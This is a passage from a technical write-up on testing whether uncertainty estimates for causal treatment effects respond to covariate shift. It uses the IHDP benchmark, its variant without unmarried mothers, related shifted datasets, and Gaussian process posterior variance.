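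The last column of the table gives the AUROC of a classifier trained to separate training inputs from test inputs. One labels the training cases 0 and the test cases 1, fits any classifier that outputs probabilities, and computes its AUROC on held-out cases. This AUROC compares the classifier's scores rather than uncertainties, and it should be close to 0.5 if the two populations are the same. For the tilted normal distribution, the best possible score is $x$, and the AUROC is $\Phi(\beta/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

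The same classifier can estimate the density ratio when it is unknown. If $\hat p(x)$ is the predicted probability that an input comes from the test set, the ratio is proportional to $\hat p(x)/(1-\hat p(x))$. Tibshirani and colleagues did this with logistic regression, which has the right form for an exponential tilt, and with random forests, which average many decision trees. Both gave an average coverage of 91.0 per cent. But in about 2 per cent of cases the forests predicted a probability of exactly 1, which makes the ratio infinite, so the researchers limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Even without any shift, the forests produced more uneven weights than logistic regression did. An experimenter should therefore also run the classifier on the unshifted control to learn how much apparent shift it finds by chance.

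Both measures become uninformative when the training set omits a group entirely. A classifier that receives the defining covariate separates the omitted cases from the training cases with an AUROC of 1, however similar they are otherwise. Refitting it without that covariate shows whether the group also differs in other ways. An alternative is to measure the distance between the datasets. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) uses a distance based on optimal transport, which is roughly the least movement needed to turn one dataset into the other. Such a distance stays finite without overlap, but it depends on how one scales the covariates. The usual definition of concept shift also requires overlap. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) proposes a replacement and a way to estimate it from finite samples.

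None of these measures uses the outcome. If a hospital changes the format of its patient numbers and the model receives them as an input, a classifier can separate old from new patients perfectly even though nothing relevant to their health has changed. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström et al., 2026) therefore distinguishes harmful shifts, which reduce a model's performance, from benign ones, which do not. An experiment that includes both kinds at similar AUROCs can show whether epistemic uncertainty rises under any shift or only under harmful ones.

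## The IHDP data and the version that leaves out unmarried mothers

The Infant Health and Development Program was a randomised trial for premature infants with low birth weight. Families in the treatment group received intensive child care and home visits from a trained provider, and the trial measured the effect on the children's cognitive test scores. Hill turned the trial into a benchmark in *Bayesian Nonparametric Modeling for Causal Inference* (2011).

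Random assignment makes treated and untreated children alike on average, which observational data do not guarantee. To imitate an observational study, Hill removed every treated child whose mother was not white. This left 747 children, 139 treated and 608 untreated. The untreated group still includes children of non-white mothers, so some untreated children have few or no treated counterparts.

Each child has 25 covariates. Six are continuous: birth weight, head circumference, weeks born preterm, birth order, an index of neonatal health, and the mother's age. The other 19 are binary and record the child's sex, whether the child was a twin or a first-born, the mother's marital status and education, her smoking, drinking and drug use during pregnancy, whether she worked, whether she had prenatal care, and which of eight sites the family lived in.

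Hill used race to decide which children to remove, but race is not among the 25 covariates. Because the simulated outcomes do not depend on race, ignorability still holds given the covariates, as *Intact-VAE* (2021) notes. For the treated-outcome model $\mu^1$, the removal is a pure covariate shift.

### The response surface

Hill kept the real covariates and treatments and simulated the outcomes, using several formulas, or response surfaces. Most later papers use a non-linear one:

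$$Y^0\sim\mathcal N\big(\exp((x+w)^\top\beta),\,1\big),\qquad Y^1\sim\mathcal N\big(x^\top\beta-\omega,\,1\big).$$

Every entry of the offset $w$ is 0.5. Each simulation draws a new coefficient for every covariate. The coefficient is 0 with probability 0.6, and otherwise it is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 with equal probability. On average, 10 of the 25 covariates affect the outcome. The constant $\omega$ sets the average effect among treated children to 4. The noise has a variance of 1 for every child, so differences in noise cannot explain why one group has larger errors than another. *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (2021) cautions that Hill did not design this surface to imitate any particular real response.

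Researchers usually generate the data with Dorie's NPCI package. Its script, *examples/ihdp_sim/data.R*, also draws an intercept between −1 and 1, which the published formulas usually omit. $\omega$ absorbs the intercept in the treated mean, but in the untreated mean the intercept multiplies every child's value by the same factor, between 0.37 and 2.72. Treatment effects therefore vary much more between children in some simulations than in others.

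This surface has two labels. *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* and *On Inductive Biases for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation* (2021) both call it Hill's setup "B", whereas Jesson and colleagues report using setting "A" of the NPCI package. In the NPCI script, setting "A" produces the exponential formula with the coefficients and probabilities above. Settings "B" and "C" produce different surfaces, which include squares and products of covariates. According to a comment in the script, the letters are those of the original paper, but they do not match for this surface.

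The public data files allow an independent check. Both means use the same coefficients, so under the exponential surface $\mu^1(x)-\ln\mu^0(x)$ must be the same for every child in a simulation. A tutorial for DoWhy, a software library for causal inference, prints the first five rows of one public NPCI file. The last two columns below are calculated from the values in those rows.

| Child | $\mu^0$ | $\mu^1$ | $\mu^1-\ln\mu^0$ | True effect |
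|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.268 | 6.854 | 5.670 | 3.59 |
| 2 | 6.636 | 7.563 | 5.670 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 1.571 | 6.122 | 5.670 | 4.55 |
| 4 | 1.245 | 5.889 | 5.670 | 4.64 |
| 5 | 1.685 | 6.192 | 5.670 | 4.51 |

The difference is constant, as the exponential surface requires. *Causal Reasoning in the Presence of Latent Confounders via Neural ADMG Learning* (2023) uses files from the same repository and describes them as Hill's setting B. Reproducing Hill's surface B with the NPCI software therefore requires setting "A".

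The constant also gives a simple formula for the treatment effect. Writing $c$ for it,

$$\mathrm{CATE}(x)=c+\ln\mu^0(x)-\mu^0(x).$$

The effect is largest where the untreated mean is 1 and falls as that mean grows. In the file above, it becomes negative once the untreated mean exceeds about 7.7. For children with a high untreated mean, an error in that mean causes an error of nearly the same size in the effect, which can reverse the treatment recommendation.

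### How the shifted version works

Jesson and colleagues ran 1,000 repetitions of their experiment, each with its own simulated outcomes. One repetition goes as follows.

1. Set aside 75 of the 747 children as the test set.
2. Split the other 672 into 70 per cent for training and 30 per cent for validation, or about 470 and 202 children.
3. Remove the children of unmarried mothers from the training set, but keep them in the test set.
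4. Delete the marital-status column, so that the model receives 24 covariates.
5. Rescale the outcomes to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training set, and train the model.
6. Predict the effect for all 75 test children, convert the predictions back to the original scale and compare them with the true effects, which contain no noise.

About 52 per cent of the mothers were married, so the third step reduces the training set from about 470 children to about 244. A typical test set has 39 children of married mothers and 36 of unmarried ones.

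Jesson and colleagues describe removing the children of unmarried mothers from the training data only, but filtering the validation set as well is safer. Their networks stop training when performance on held-out data no longer improves, so any of these children left in the validation set could influence the finished model.

The rescaling matters for comparing the uncertainty of models trained on different sets. Suppose two models both give a variance of 0.1 on the rescaled outcome, but the standard deviation of the outcomes is 2 in one training set and 3 in the other. On the original scale, the variances are 0.4 and 0.9.

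### Why marital status

Jesson and colleagues give three reasons for choosing marital status. It divides the children almost evenly. It is only mildly associated with treatment, so the experiment tests covariate shift rather than unobserved confounding. Finally, the two groups differ in their other covariates. A logistic regression on those covariates predicts marital status with an accuracy of 0.75, whereas always guessing "married" would give 0.52. The groups also looked distinct in a t-SNE plot, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions.

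Jesson and colleagues report a "log odds ratio" of 2.22 for the association between the mother's marital status and treatment. The odds ratio compares the odds that a treated child's mother was married with the same odds for an untreated child. A log odds ratio of 2.22 would mean an odds ratio of $e^{2.22}\approx9.2$, which is a strong association. "Mild" would describe the association much better if 2.22 were the plain odds ratio.

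*Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021), a later paper by Jesson and colleagues, lists the adjusted mutual information between each binary covariate and the treatment, which can be used to check the readings of 2.22. This measure of association is about 0 for unrelated variables and 1 for variables that determine each other. For marital status it is 0.02. With 139 treated children, 608 untreated children and 52 per cent of mothers married, each reading of 2.22 implies a different split of the data and a different value of this measure.

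| Reading of 2.22 | Married, of 139 treated | Married, of 608 untreated | Adjusted mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain odds ratio | 94 | 294 | 0.02 |
| Log odds ratio | 122 | 266 | 0.11 |

Only the plain odds ratio matches the published value, so the word "log" is almost certainly a mistake. The association is as mild as Jesson and colleagues describe it. It probably results from Hill's removal of treated children, since the original trial assigned treatment at random.

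Even a strong association between marital status and treatment could not have confounded the shifted training set, because a confounder has to differ between treated and untreated children and every mother in that set is married. The odds ratio still matters because it determines how many children each outcome model loses. If it is 2.22, leaving out unmarried mothers removes about 32 per cent of the treated children and 52 per cent of the untreated.

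### The smaller training set

Removing nearly half of the training data raises epistemic uncertainty even for children who are as familiar as before. Linear regression shows roughly how much. With $p$ parameters, $n$ training cases and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the fitted mean at a training input $x_i$ is $\sigma^2x_i^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i$, where $X$ is the matrix of training inputs. Its average over the training set is

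$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\big)=\frac{\sigma^2p}{n}.$$

Suppose one regression predicts outcomes for treated children and another predicts outcomes for untreated children. Each has 25 parameters, 24 for the remaining covariates and one for the intercept, and the noise variance is 1. Adding the two regressions' average variances gives a rough figure for the variance of the estimated effect.

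| Training set | Treated | Untreated | Variance, treated mean | Variance, untreated mean | Variance, effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 470 children | 87 | 383 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 244 children of married mothers | 59 | 185 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| 244 children at random | 45 | 199 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.68 |

When only the children of married mothers remain, the variance is about 1.6 times as high as with the full training set. Unfamiliar children do not contribute to this increase, because each figure is an average over the model's own training inputs. Neural networks do not follow the formula exactly, but their predictions also tend to differ more from one another when they have less training data.

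The last row of the table shows that the usual control, a random training set of the same size, is not quite right here. Treatment was more common among the children of married mothers, so the random sample contains fewer treated children than the shifted training set. It therefore has a higher variance, which could hide a real response to the shift. A better control draws 59 treated and 185 untreated children at random from the full training set, to match the size of each treatment group in the shifted set.

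Jesson and colleagues also report results on the unaltered IHDP, but they train those models on the full set, so a comparison with the shifted IHDP mixes the effect of the shift with the effect of having less training data. Their main comparison is unaffected because it applies different deferral rules to the same trained model, so the training set is the same size for every rule.

### The hidden variable

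Deleting the marital-status column is more serious because marital status, like any other covariate, can affect the outcome in Hill's surface. If two untreated children have the same values for the other 24 covariates but only one has a married mother, that child's expected outcome is $e^b$ times the other's, where $b$ is the coefficient on marital status.

| Coefficient $b$ | Probability | Ratio of untreated means, married to unmarried |
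|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.49 |

In a simulation where the coefficient is 0.4, suppose two children are identical in everything the model receives, but one has an unmarried mother and the other a married mother. Without treatment, their expected outcomes are 2.00 and 2.98, respectively. With treatment, they are 6.00 and 6.40, so the true effects are 4.00 and 3.42. A model that has perfectly learned the training data predicts 3.42 for both children, because all the mothers in that data were married. Its prediction for the child of the unmarried mother is too low by 0.58.

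The error grows with the untreated mean. Suppose that, for another pair in the same simulation, the untreated mean is 6.00 with an unmarried mother and 8.95 with a married one. The treated means are 7.10 and 7.50, so the true effects are 1.10 and −1.45. The model predicts −1.45 for both, and following that prediction would mean withholding a treatment that would help the unmarried mother's child.

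Hiding the covariate used for selection therefore adds concept shift in every simulation where that covariate's coefficient is not zero. More data on married mothers would bring the models' predictions closer together, but they would still be wrong.

The models never receive race, but Hill's removal of children by race did not cause this problem, because race has no effect on the simulated outcomes. Hiding the variable that defines an excluded group is harmless only if the outcome does not depend on that variable given the visible covariates.

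How far an uncertainty estimate can respond to the missing group depends on how closely marital status is related to the visible covariates. Write $v$ for the visible covariates, $u(v)$ for the trained model's epistemic uncertainty and $h$ for marital status, with $h=1$ for married mothers. If $h$ were independent of $v$, children of married and unmarried mothers would have the same distribution of visible covariates, and for every threshold $a$,

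$$P\big(u(v)>a\mid h=0\big)=P\big(u(v)>a\mid h=1\big).$$

The two groups would then have the same average uncertainty, and the AUROC would be 0.5 apart from sampling error. This would hold for MC dropout, a deep ensemble or any other estimator that receives only $v$. The errors could still be much larger for the children of unmarried mothers, as in the example above. Improving the estimator could not reveal these errors, because the training data would already cover the values of $v$ found among these children.

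In IHDP, marital status is related to $v$, and the accuracy of 0.75 gives a rough idea of how well an estimator can separate the two groups. No score computed from $v$ can separate them better than the best possible classifier of marital status from $v$. If the classifier's scores were normally distributed with equal variance in each group, and the groups were of equal size, an accuracy of 0.75 would put the two means 1.35 standard deviations apart and give an AUROC of about 0.83. The true ceiling may be higher, because a more flexible classifier might do better than logistic regression, but an estimator that tracked unfamiliarity perfectly could still have an AUROC well below 1.

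The relation also helps with only some of the children. If an unmarried mother's other covariates are typical of married mothers, her child tends to get a low uncertainty estimate, even though the prediction still has the full error from the missing coefficient. The child of a married mother with unusual covariates can get a high estimate, although the hidden variable causes no error in that prediction.

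In *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026) measured how hiding marital status affects error when no group is missing from training. In each of 100 trials, they compared models given all 25 covariates with models given all but marital status, keeping the same children, outcomes and data split. Without marital status, the error rose markedly for CausalPFN, a network pretrained on many simulated datasets, and for three estimators that use TabPFN, a pretrained network for tables. It changed less for Do-PFN and CausalFM, two other networks pretrained on simulated datasets.

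These results do not show how large the error is in shifted IHDP. Jung and colleagues followed the design of *Quantifying Ignorance*, in which the coefficient of marital status is between 0.1 and 0.5, so this hidden variable always affects the outcome. Their training data also include both married and unmarried mothers, so marital status can act as a confounder. They write that the rise in error combines the effect of confounding with the loss of information about who benefits most from treatment. In shifted IHDP, the training data have no such confounding, but leaving out unmarried mothers adds a separate error.

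Jesson and colleagues hid marital status from the model because, they argue, including it would make the shift trivial to detect. Every training record would have the same value in that column, and about half of the test records would have another. They also consider the hidden version more realistic, since observational data often omit factors that matter. Historical bias can leave a social group out of a dataset without any column that records the omission, and a model may then make confident but uninformed predictions for members of that group.

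This is a good argument for including such a case in an evaluation, and it gets some support from Liu and colleagues' finding that concept shift explains most large drops in accuracy between places. But including the case changes what the test can show. If a child of an unmarried mother gets a low uncertainty estimate and a wrong prediction, that counts against the estimator only if the record was unfamiliar, and it may not have been.

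An experimenter can use the random coefficients to separate the two explanations. In about 600 of the 1,000 simulations, the coefficient of marital status is zero, so hiding the column removes no information about the outcome and the shift is a pure covariate shift in the visible covariates. The other 400 or so also have concept shift. The public files contain the noiseless untreated means, whose logarithms are exactly linear in the covariates, so an ordinary regression of these logarithms on all 25 covariates recovers the coefficient in each file. The experimenter can then report the two sets of simulations separately instead of averaging over all 1,000.

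## Other ways to put shift into IHDP, and the faults of the base data

The version of IHDP without unmarried mothers mixes covariate shift with concept shift. Two later teams built shifted versions by other methods. Both measured how accurate the effect estimates were, not how uncertainty responded, but either dataset could be used to test uncertainty provided that only the covariates changed.

### Redrawing two covariates

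*Causal-EPIG* (Gao, Fawkes and Sejdinovic, 2025) studies active learning, which here means choosing whose outcome to measure when measurements are expensive. It splits the 747 children into 523 for training and 224 for testing. In the shifted version, it replaces every test child's birth weight and head circumference with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.5.

They also change the outcome formulas in the test set. The two redrawn covariates no longer affect the untreated mean, and the treated mean becomes

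$$\mu^1(x)=\mu^0(x)+3\,x_{\text{weight}}\,x_{\text{head}}.$$

The true effect in the test set is therefore $3\,x_{\text{weight}}\,x_{\text{head}}$, which lies between 0 and 0.75 and averages 0.19. In the training data, the average effect among treated children is 4. A model that has learned the training data perfectly will be wrong about most of the test children, because the new formula applies only to the test set and the training data contain no evidence of it. Gao and colleagues call this a covariate shift scenario, although they acknowledge that the model also faces a new form of treatment effect. In the terms used here, it combines covariate shift and concept shift.

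Restoring the original formulas would make this a pure covariate shift, but it still wouldn't be a good test of whether the model's uncertainty warns of the shift. The new values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.5. Because the continuous covariates are standardised, this range runs from the average to half a standard deviation above it, in the middle of the training data. In a linear regression, a standardised covariate that is uncorrelated with the others adds about $\sigma^2x^2/n$ to the variance of the fitted mean. The average of $x^2$ is 1 in the training population but only 0.08 for the new values, so this part of the uncertainty should fall.

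Redrawing also breaks the links between covariates. A child born exceptionally early can end up with an above-average birth weight, a combination that is rare even though each value is common. This makes it hard to predict whether average uncertainty should rise or fall.

Gao and colleagues also use synthetic data in which only the covariates shift. In one example, the single covariate follows a standard normal distribution in training and is uniform between 0.2 and 0.5 in the test set, while the effect is $2x+2-4\sin(2x)$ in both. About 11 per cent of the 2,000 training cases, or roughly 220, fall inside the test interval. A classifier could separate the two populations with an AUROC of about 0.94, slightly higher than for an exponential tilt of two standard deviations. Yet uncertainty in the test interval should be lower than average, because the interval is near the centre of the training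 data. A high AUROC can therefore mean either that the test cases lie outside the training data or that they are concentrated in one part of it.

An experimenter who wants unfamiliar cases could instead redraw a covariate between 2 and 2.5, where the average of $x^2$ is 5.1, and compute the true effects from the original formulas. The training outcomes should then come from children chosen at random. In the shifted experiments of Gao and colleagues, the active learning method uses the test covariates to select training outcomes that reduce uncertainty about the test cases, which could remove the rise the experimenter is looking for.

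### Clusters of children as sites

In *Transfer Learning for Meta-analysis Under Covariate Shift*, Wang, Abdeen and Ayer (2026) combine data from several trials to estimate treatment effects at a new site. To imitate separate sites, they standardise the IHDP covariates and divide the children into six clusters with k-means, which assigns each child to the nearest of six centres. One cluster is the target site and the other five are the sources.

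Cluster membership depends only on the covariates, and the outcome formulas stay the same, so this is pure covariate shift as long as the model receives all the covariates. The shift is severe because no combination of covariates belongs to two clusters. In the paper's synthetic data, Wang and colleagues add site-specific deviations to the outcome formulas, which introduces concept shift as well.

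What distinguishes the clusters depends partly on the standardisation. For a binary covariate with prevalence $p$, the squared distance between a standardised 0 and 1 is

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)}.$$

This is 4 for a trait that half the children have and 21 for one that 5 per cent have. Rare traits can therefore strongly influence the clusters even when they do not affect the outcome, so outcomes in an easily recognised cluster may not be hard to predict.

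Wang and colleagues also give most of their methods some outcomes from the target site, because they aim to adapt to it. A test of uncertainty would have to withhold those outcomes. In their main experiment, the outcomes come from 25 to 100 treated children and 25 to 100 untreated ones. IHDP has only 139 treated children, so at most one of the six clusters could supply 100 without repeats.

The clusters determine the size of the shift, so the experimenter can't set it directly. Using each cluster as the target in turn would produce six shifts that differ in direction as well as size. The ACIC 2016 benchmark, from a causal inference competition, offers more control. It has 4,802 cases with 58 real covariates, and 77 simulated settings that vary in overlap, among other things. Poor overlap is a covariate shift for one of the two outcome models, so comparing these settings could show whether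 uncertainty about the effect grows as overlap gets worse.

### Estimators that suit the response surface

All these versions of IHDP keep its simulated training outcomes. In *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, Curth and van der Schaar examine why TARNet, a neural network, had repeatedly beaten causal forests on IHDP. TARNet predicts the two potential outcomes from shared layers and subtracts one from the other. A causal forest averages many decision trees that estimate the effect directly.

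Part of the explanation is the form of the effect. In another paper, Curth and van der Schaar (2021), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, give a bound for methods that subtract two outcome estimates:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\tau-\tau)^2\big]\le 2\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\mu^1-\mu^1)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\mu^0-\mu^0)^2\big]\Big).$$

A method that estimates both outcomes and subtracts them is limited by the harder one. A method that estimates the effect directly can do better if the effect is simpler than the outcomes. In IHDP, the treated mean is linear and the untreated mean is exponential, so their difference is about as complicated as the exponential, and direct estimation has little to gain. TARNet has a further advantage because both means depend on the same weighted sum of covariates, which its shared layers can learn once.

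Forests also have trouble with the exponential itself. They predict by averaging nearby outcomes, so their predictions are too flat at the edge of the data, where the exponential is steepest. Forests were more accurate than networks when effects varied little between children, but did much worse when effects varied a lot, mainly because of the few children with the highest untreated means.

To check the explanation, Curth and van der Schaar added the untreated mean to the treated mean, so the exponential cancels in the difference between the outcomes and the effect is linear. Almost all the rankings reversed, and causal forests became the most accurate method throughout.

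Switching to ACIC 2016 does not remove the problem. Its organisers converted 27 count variables to binary ones before simulating the outcomes, which suits decision trees because they split variables at thresholds. Forests outperformed networks in the settings Curth and van der Schaar examined, but the networks improved substantially when given the converted variables. Comparing a forest's uncertainty with a network's on either benchmark therefore partly measures how well each model suits the outcome formulas. Comparing different uncertainty estimates for the same kind of model, such as MC dropout and a deep ensemble of identical networks, avoids much of this problem.

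### A few simulations dominate the average

Hill fixed the average effect among treated children but let the variation between children differ from one simulation to the next. Across 100 simulations, *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* reports standard deviations of the true effect between 0.04 and 51.51.

The exponential explains this range. If the logarithm of the untreated mean is normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the untreated mean has a standard deviation of

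$$e^{m+s^2/2}\sqrt{e^{s^2}-1}.$$

This is 1.6 when $m=1$ and $s=0.5$, and 43 when $m=3$ and $s=1$. A few more covariates with non-zero coefficients can therefore change the scale of the effects by a large factor.

Errors grow with the scale, so an average over simulations depends mainly on the simulations with the largest scales. In *Asymmetrical Latent Representation for Individual Treatment Effect Modeling*, Lacombe and Sebag (2025) likewise found that simulations with widely varying effects accounted for a large fraction of their own estimator's total error. In the cluster experiments of Wang and colleagues, the standard deviation of the error across simulations exceeded its mean in nearly every case. One method used no outcomes from the target site, yet its average error rose from 2.64 to 3.79 as the number of available target outcomes increased from 25 to 200. With 50 simulations and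 standard deviations this large, this difference could easily arise by chance.

*B-SLIM* (Balci, van de Wiel and Hoogland, 2026) shows the effect on rankings clearly in a comparison of two Bayesian methods on 100 IHDP simulations. Bayesian causal forests (BCF) model the treatment effect with decision trees, while B-SLIM models it as a linear function with interactions between covariates. BCF was more accurate in 75 of the 100 simulations, but the average root mean squared errors were almost equal, at 1.72 for BCF and 1.74 for B-SLIM. The table divides the simulations into quarters by the standard deviation of the true treatment effect.

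| Standard deviation of effect | BCF more accurate | Error of B-SLIM minus error of BCF | Coverage, BCF | Coverage, B-SLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03–1.08 | 24 of 25 | 0.139 | 96.1% | 96.3% |
| 1.15–2.54 | 23 of 25 | 0.126 | 92.8% | 94.4% |
| 2.57–5.55 | 19 of 25 | 0.149 | 89.8% | 93.2% |
| 5.67–43.22 | 9 of 25 | −0.338 | 87.0% | 88.0% |

B-SLIM's advantage in the last quarter nearly cancels BCF's advantage in the other three.

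*Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* suggests normalising the errors or using paired tests, which compare two methods within each simulation. One way to normalise is to divide each simulation's error by the standard deviation of its true effects, so that a value of 1 means the model did no better than assigning the true average effect to everyone. However, simulations whose effects vary least can then dominate the average. An error of 0.4 becomes 10 when the standard deviation is 0.04, and 0.008 when it is 51.51. Dividing by the standard deviation of the observed outcomes is safer, because noise keeps that standard deviation from falling much below 1.

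Balci et al. and Wang et al. also report measures that depend less on scale. The rank correlation compares the order of the estimated effects with the order of the true ones. The calibration slope is the slope from regressing the true effects on the estimates, and is ideally 1. A slope above 1 means the estimates vary too little between children, and a slope below 1 usually means they vary too much.

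These measures can change which method looks better. Balci and colleagues tested an S-learner, which fits one outcome model with treatment as an input, and a DR-learner, which estimates the effect in two stages. The DR-learner had the lower average error (2.34 against 3.11), but the S-learner had the higher rank correlation (0.82 against 0.72) and a slightly lower median error. The S-learner put the children in a better order, but its slope of 1.82 shows that it greatly understated the differences between them.

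Neither the rank correlation nor the slope detects a constant error. Both can be perfect even if every estimate is too low by 3. An omitted covariate can cause such an error throughout a shifted group, so a test under shift also needs the average error for that group.

### How the scale affects uncertainty

Uncertainty about an effect has the same units as the effect, so it has the same scale problem. Balci and colleagues report an average 95 per cent interval width of 4.55 for BCF and 5.04 for B-SLIM. The published standard errors imply that the widths had standard deviations of about 6.4 and 5.5 across simulations, both larger than the averages.

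Pooling children from different simulations can therefore hide a response to shift. Suppose that in one simulation every familiar child has an uncertainty of 0.1 and every shifted child 0.2, and in another the values are 10 and 20. The AUROC is 1 within each simulation. If we pool the two, it falls to 0.75, because shifted children from the first have lower uncertainty than familiar children from the second. With many simulations on very different scales, it would approach 0.5.

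Pooling simulations can also make a useless uncertainty estimate look informative. If a model gave every child in a simulation the same uncertainty, it could not identify the children with the largest errors. But if that uncertainty were higher in simulations with larger effects, it would correlate with error in the pooled data. Both the AUROC and the correlation with error should therefore be computed within each simulation first.

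Coverage can also fall without any added shift. In the table, the share of true effects inside BCF's 95 per cent intervals fell from 96.1 to 87.0 per cent as the variation in effects grew. Low coverage after a shift is therefore weak evidence that the shift caused it, unless a control from the same simulation has better coverage.

Balci and colleagues correct the interval widths by multiplying them by a constant, chosen for each simulation from the other 99. The constant was about 1.19 for BCF and 1.11 for B-SLIM. This makes the two methods easier to compare, but one constant cannot fit every simulation. If the errors were normally distributed, BCF's intervals would need a factor of about 0.95 in the first quarter of simulations and 1.29 in the last. The correction also uses the true effects, which are known only in simulations.

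Scale varies within a simulation too. If $b_j$ is the coefficient of covariate $x_j$, the effect changes with that covariate at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CATE}(x)}{\partial x_j}=b_j\big(1-\mu^0(x)\big).$$

Where the untreated mean is 1, the effect is locally flat. Where it is 10, the effect changes at a rate of $-9b_j$. Since the coefficients are never negative, shifting the test population towards higher values of a covariate tends to move it to a steeper part of the surface, and shifting it towards lower values does the opposite. Errors and uncertainties may therefore differ between the two directions even when the cases are equally unfamiliar.

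### A protocol for a cleaner test

The following design is a proposal based on these criticisms and has no results yet. Its shifted covariate is the mother's age, standardised and written $z$.

1. Keep the real covariates and treatments of all 747 children, and simulate outcomes with Hill's exponential surface. Within a simulation, use the same formulas for training and testing. Run each simulation twice, once with a coefficient of 0 for the mother's age and once with 0.4, and leave the other coefficients unchanged.
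2. Set aside 247 children at random as a permanent test set. The other 500 form the training pool.
3. Keep each child in the pool with probability
$$q(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta z}},$$
and repeat this with $\beta$ equal to 0, 1, 2 and 4. At 0 there is no shift. At higher values, children of older mothers become rare in training.
4. For each shifted training set, draw a control from the same pool at random, with the same numbers of treated and untreated children.
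5. Train the same kind of model on both sets, with the mother's age among the inputs. Convert all predictions and uncertainties back to the original outcome scale.
6. For each test child, divide the shifted model's uncertainty by the control's. Summarise these ratios within each simulation before combining simulations. Divide errors by the standard deviation of the outcomes in the whole pool, so that both models use the same unit.
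7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with negative values of $\beta$, which make younger mothers rare instead.
8. Repeat everything with the mother's age removed from the inputs of both models.

If $z$ has a symmetric distribution, about half the pool remains at every strength, because $q(z)+q(-z)=1$. Otherwise, adding a constant to the exponent can keep the expected size at 250. The density ratio between test and training populations is $(1+e^{\beta z})/2$. The table gives exact probabilities and ratios, and the average age for a normal distribution.

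| $\beta$ | Chance of keeping a child at $z=-1$ | Chance at $z=1$ | Density ratio at $z=2$ | Average $z$ in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 4.2 | −0.41 |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 28 | −0.61 |
| 4 | 98% | 2% | 1,491 | −0.73 |

As $\beta$ increases further, the design comes closer to excluding all mothers above the average age. The same experiment can therefore range from no shift to a missing group without changing the expected size of the training set.

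When the mother's age is visible to the model and its coefficient is 0.4, a sound estimator should give ratios above 1 for children of older mothers and below 1 for children of younger mothers, because the shifted set contains fewer older mothers and more younger ones than the control. The difference should grow with $\beta$. If the ratio rises equally for everyone, the model is not identifying which children are unfamiliar. With a coefficient of 0, age has no effect on the outcome, so a rise in uncertainty for children of older mothers may be a false alarm. The rise could still be reasonable, because the model has little evidence that their outcomes follow the same pattern.

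Removing age from the inputs adds concept shift when its coefficient is 0.4. If age were normally distributed and independent of the other covariates, and both models had learned their training data perfectly, the shifted model at $\beta=2$ would predict an untreated mean about a quarter lower than the control model's for every test child. In the real data, as in the version without unmarried mothers, uncertainty can distinguish the rare group only through visible covariates related to the hidden covariate, such as the mother's education.

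## Models whose uncertainty rises with distance by construction

For some models, we can derive how uncertainty responds to unfamiliar inputs without running an experiment. The clearest case is the Gaussian process, which treats the unknown outcome function as random. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over functions chosen before seeing the data. Conditioning on the training data gives a posterior distribution, which favours functions that fit the data. The posterior variance at $x$ measures how much the values of these functions differ there, so it is epistemic uncertainty in the sense used here.

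### Gaussian processes

Under the prior, the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. The kernel is stationary if it depends only on the difference between them, as the common squared exponential kernel does:

$$k(x,x')=\lambda^2\exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

Here $\lambda^2$ is the prior variance. The length scale $\ell$ is roughly how far one must move before the function can change much. With $n$ training inputs and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior variance is

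$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)\mid\mathcal D]=k(x,x)-k_x^\top(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k_x,$$

where $K$ holds the covariances among the training inputs and $k_x$ holds those between $x$ and each training input. The first term is the prior variance, and the second is the reduction due to the data. Far from every training input, $k_x$ is close to zero, so the data reduce the variance very little.

With one training point at 0, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the formula becomes

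$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)\mid\mathcal D]=1-\frac{e^{-x^2/\ell^2}}{1.01}.$$

| Distance from the training point | Variance, $\ell=0.3$ | Variance, $\ell=1$ | Variance, $\ell=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The variance rises with distance and then levels off at the prior variance. With a length scale of 1, inputs at distances of 3 and 30 have almost the same variance. An alarm that only has to separate familiar from unfamiliar cases still works, but the error can keep growing after the variance levels off. Gramacy, in *Gaussian Process Regression*, a chapter of his book *Surrogates*, points out that the mean prediction also levels off, at the prior mean. Suppose the prior mean is 0, the prior standard deviation is 3 and the true function is $e^x$, like the untreated mean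 in IHDP. At $x=4$ the true value is about 55, but the posterior standard deviation cannot exceed 3.

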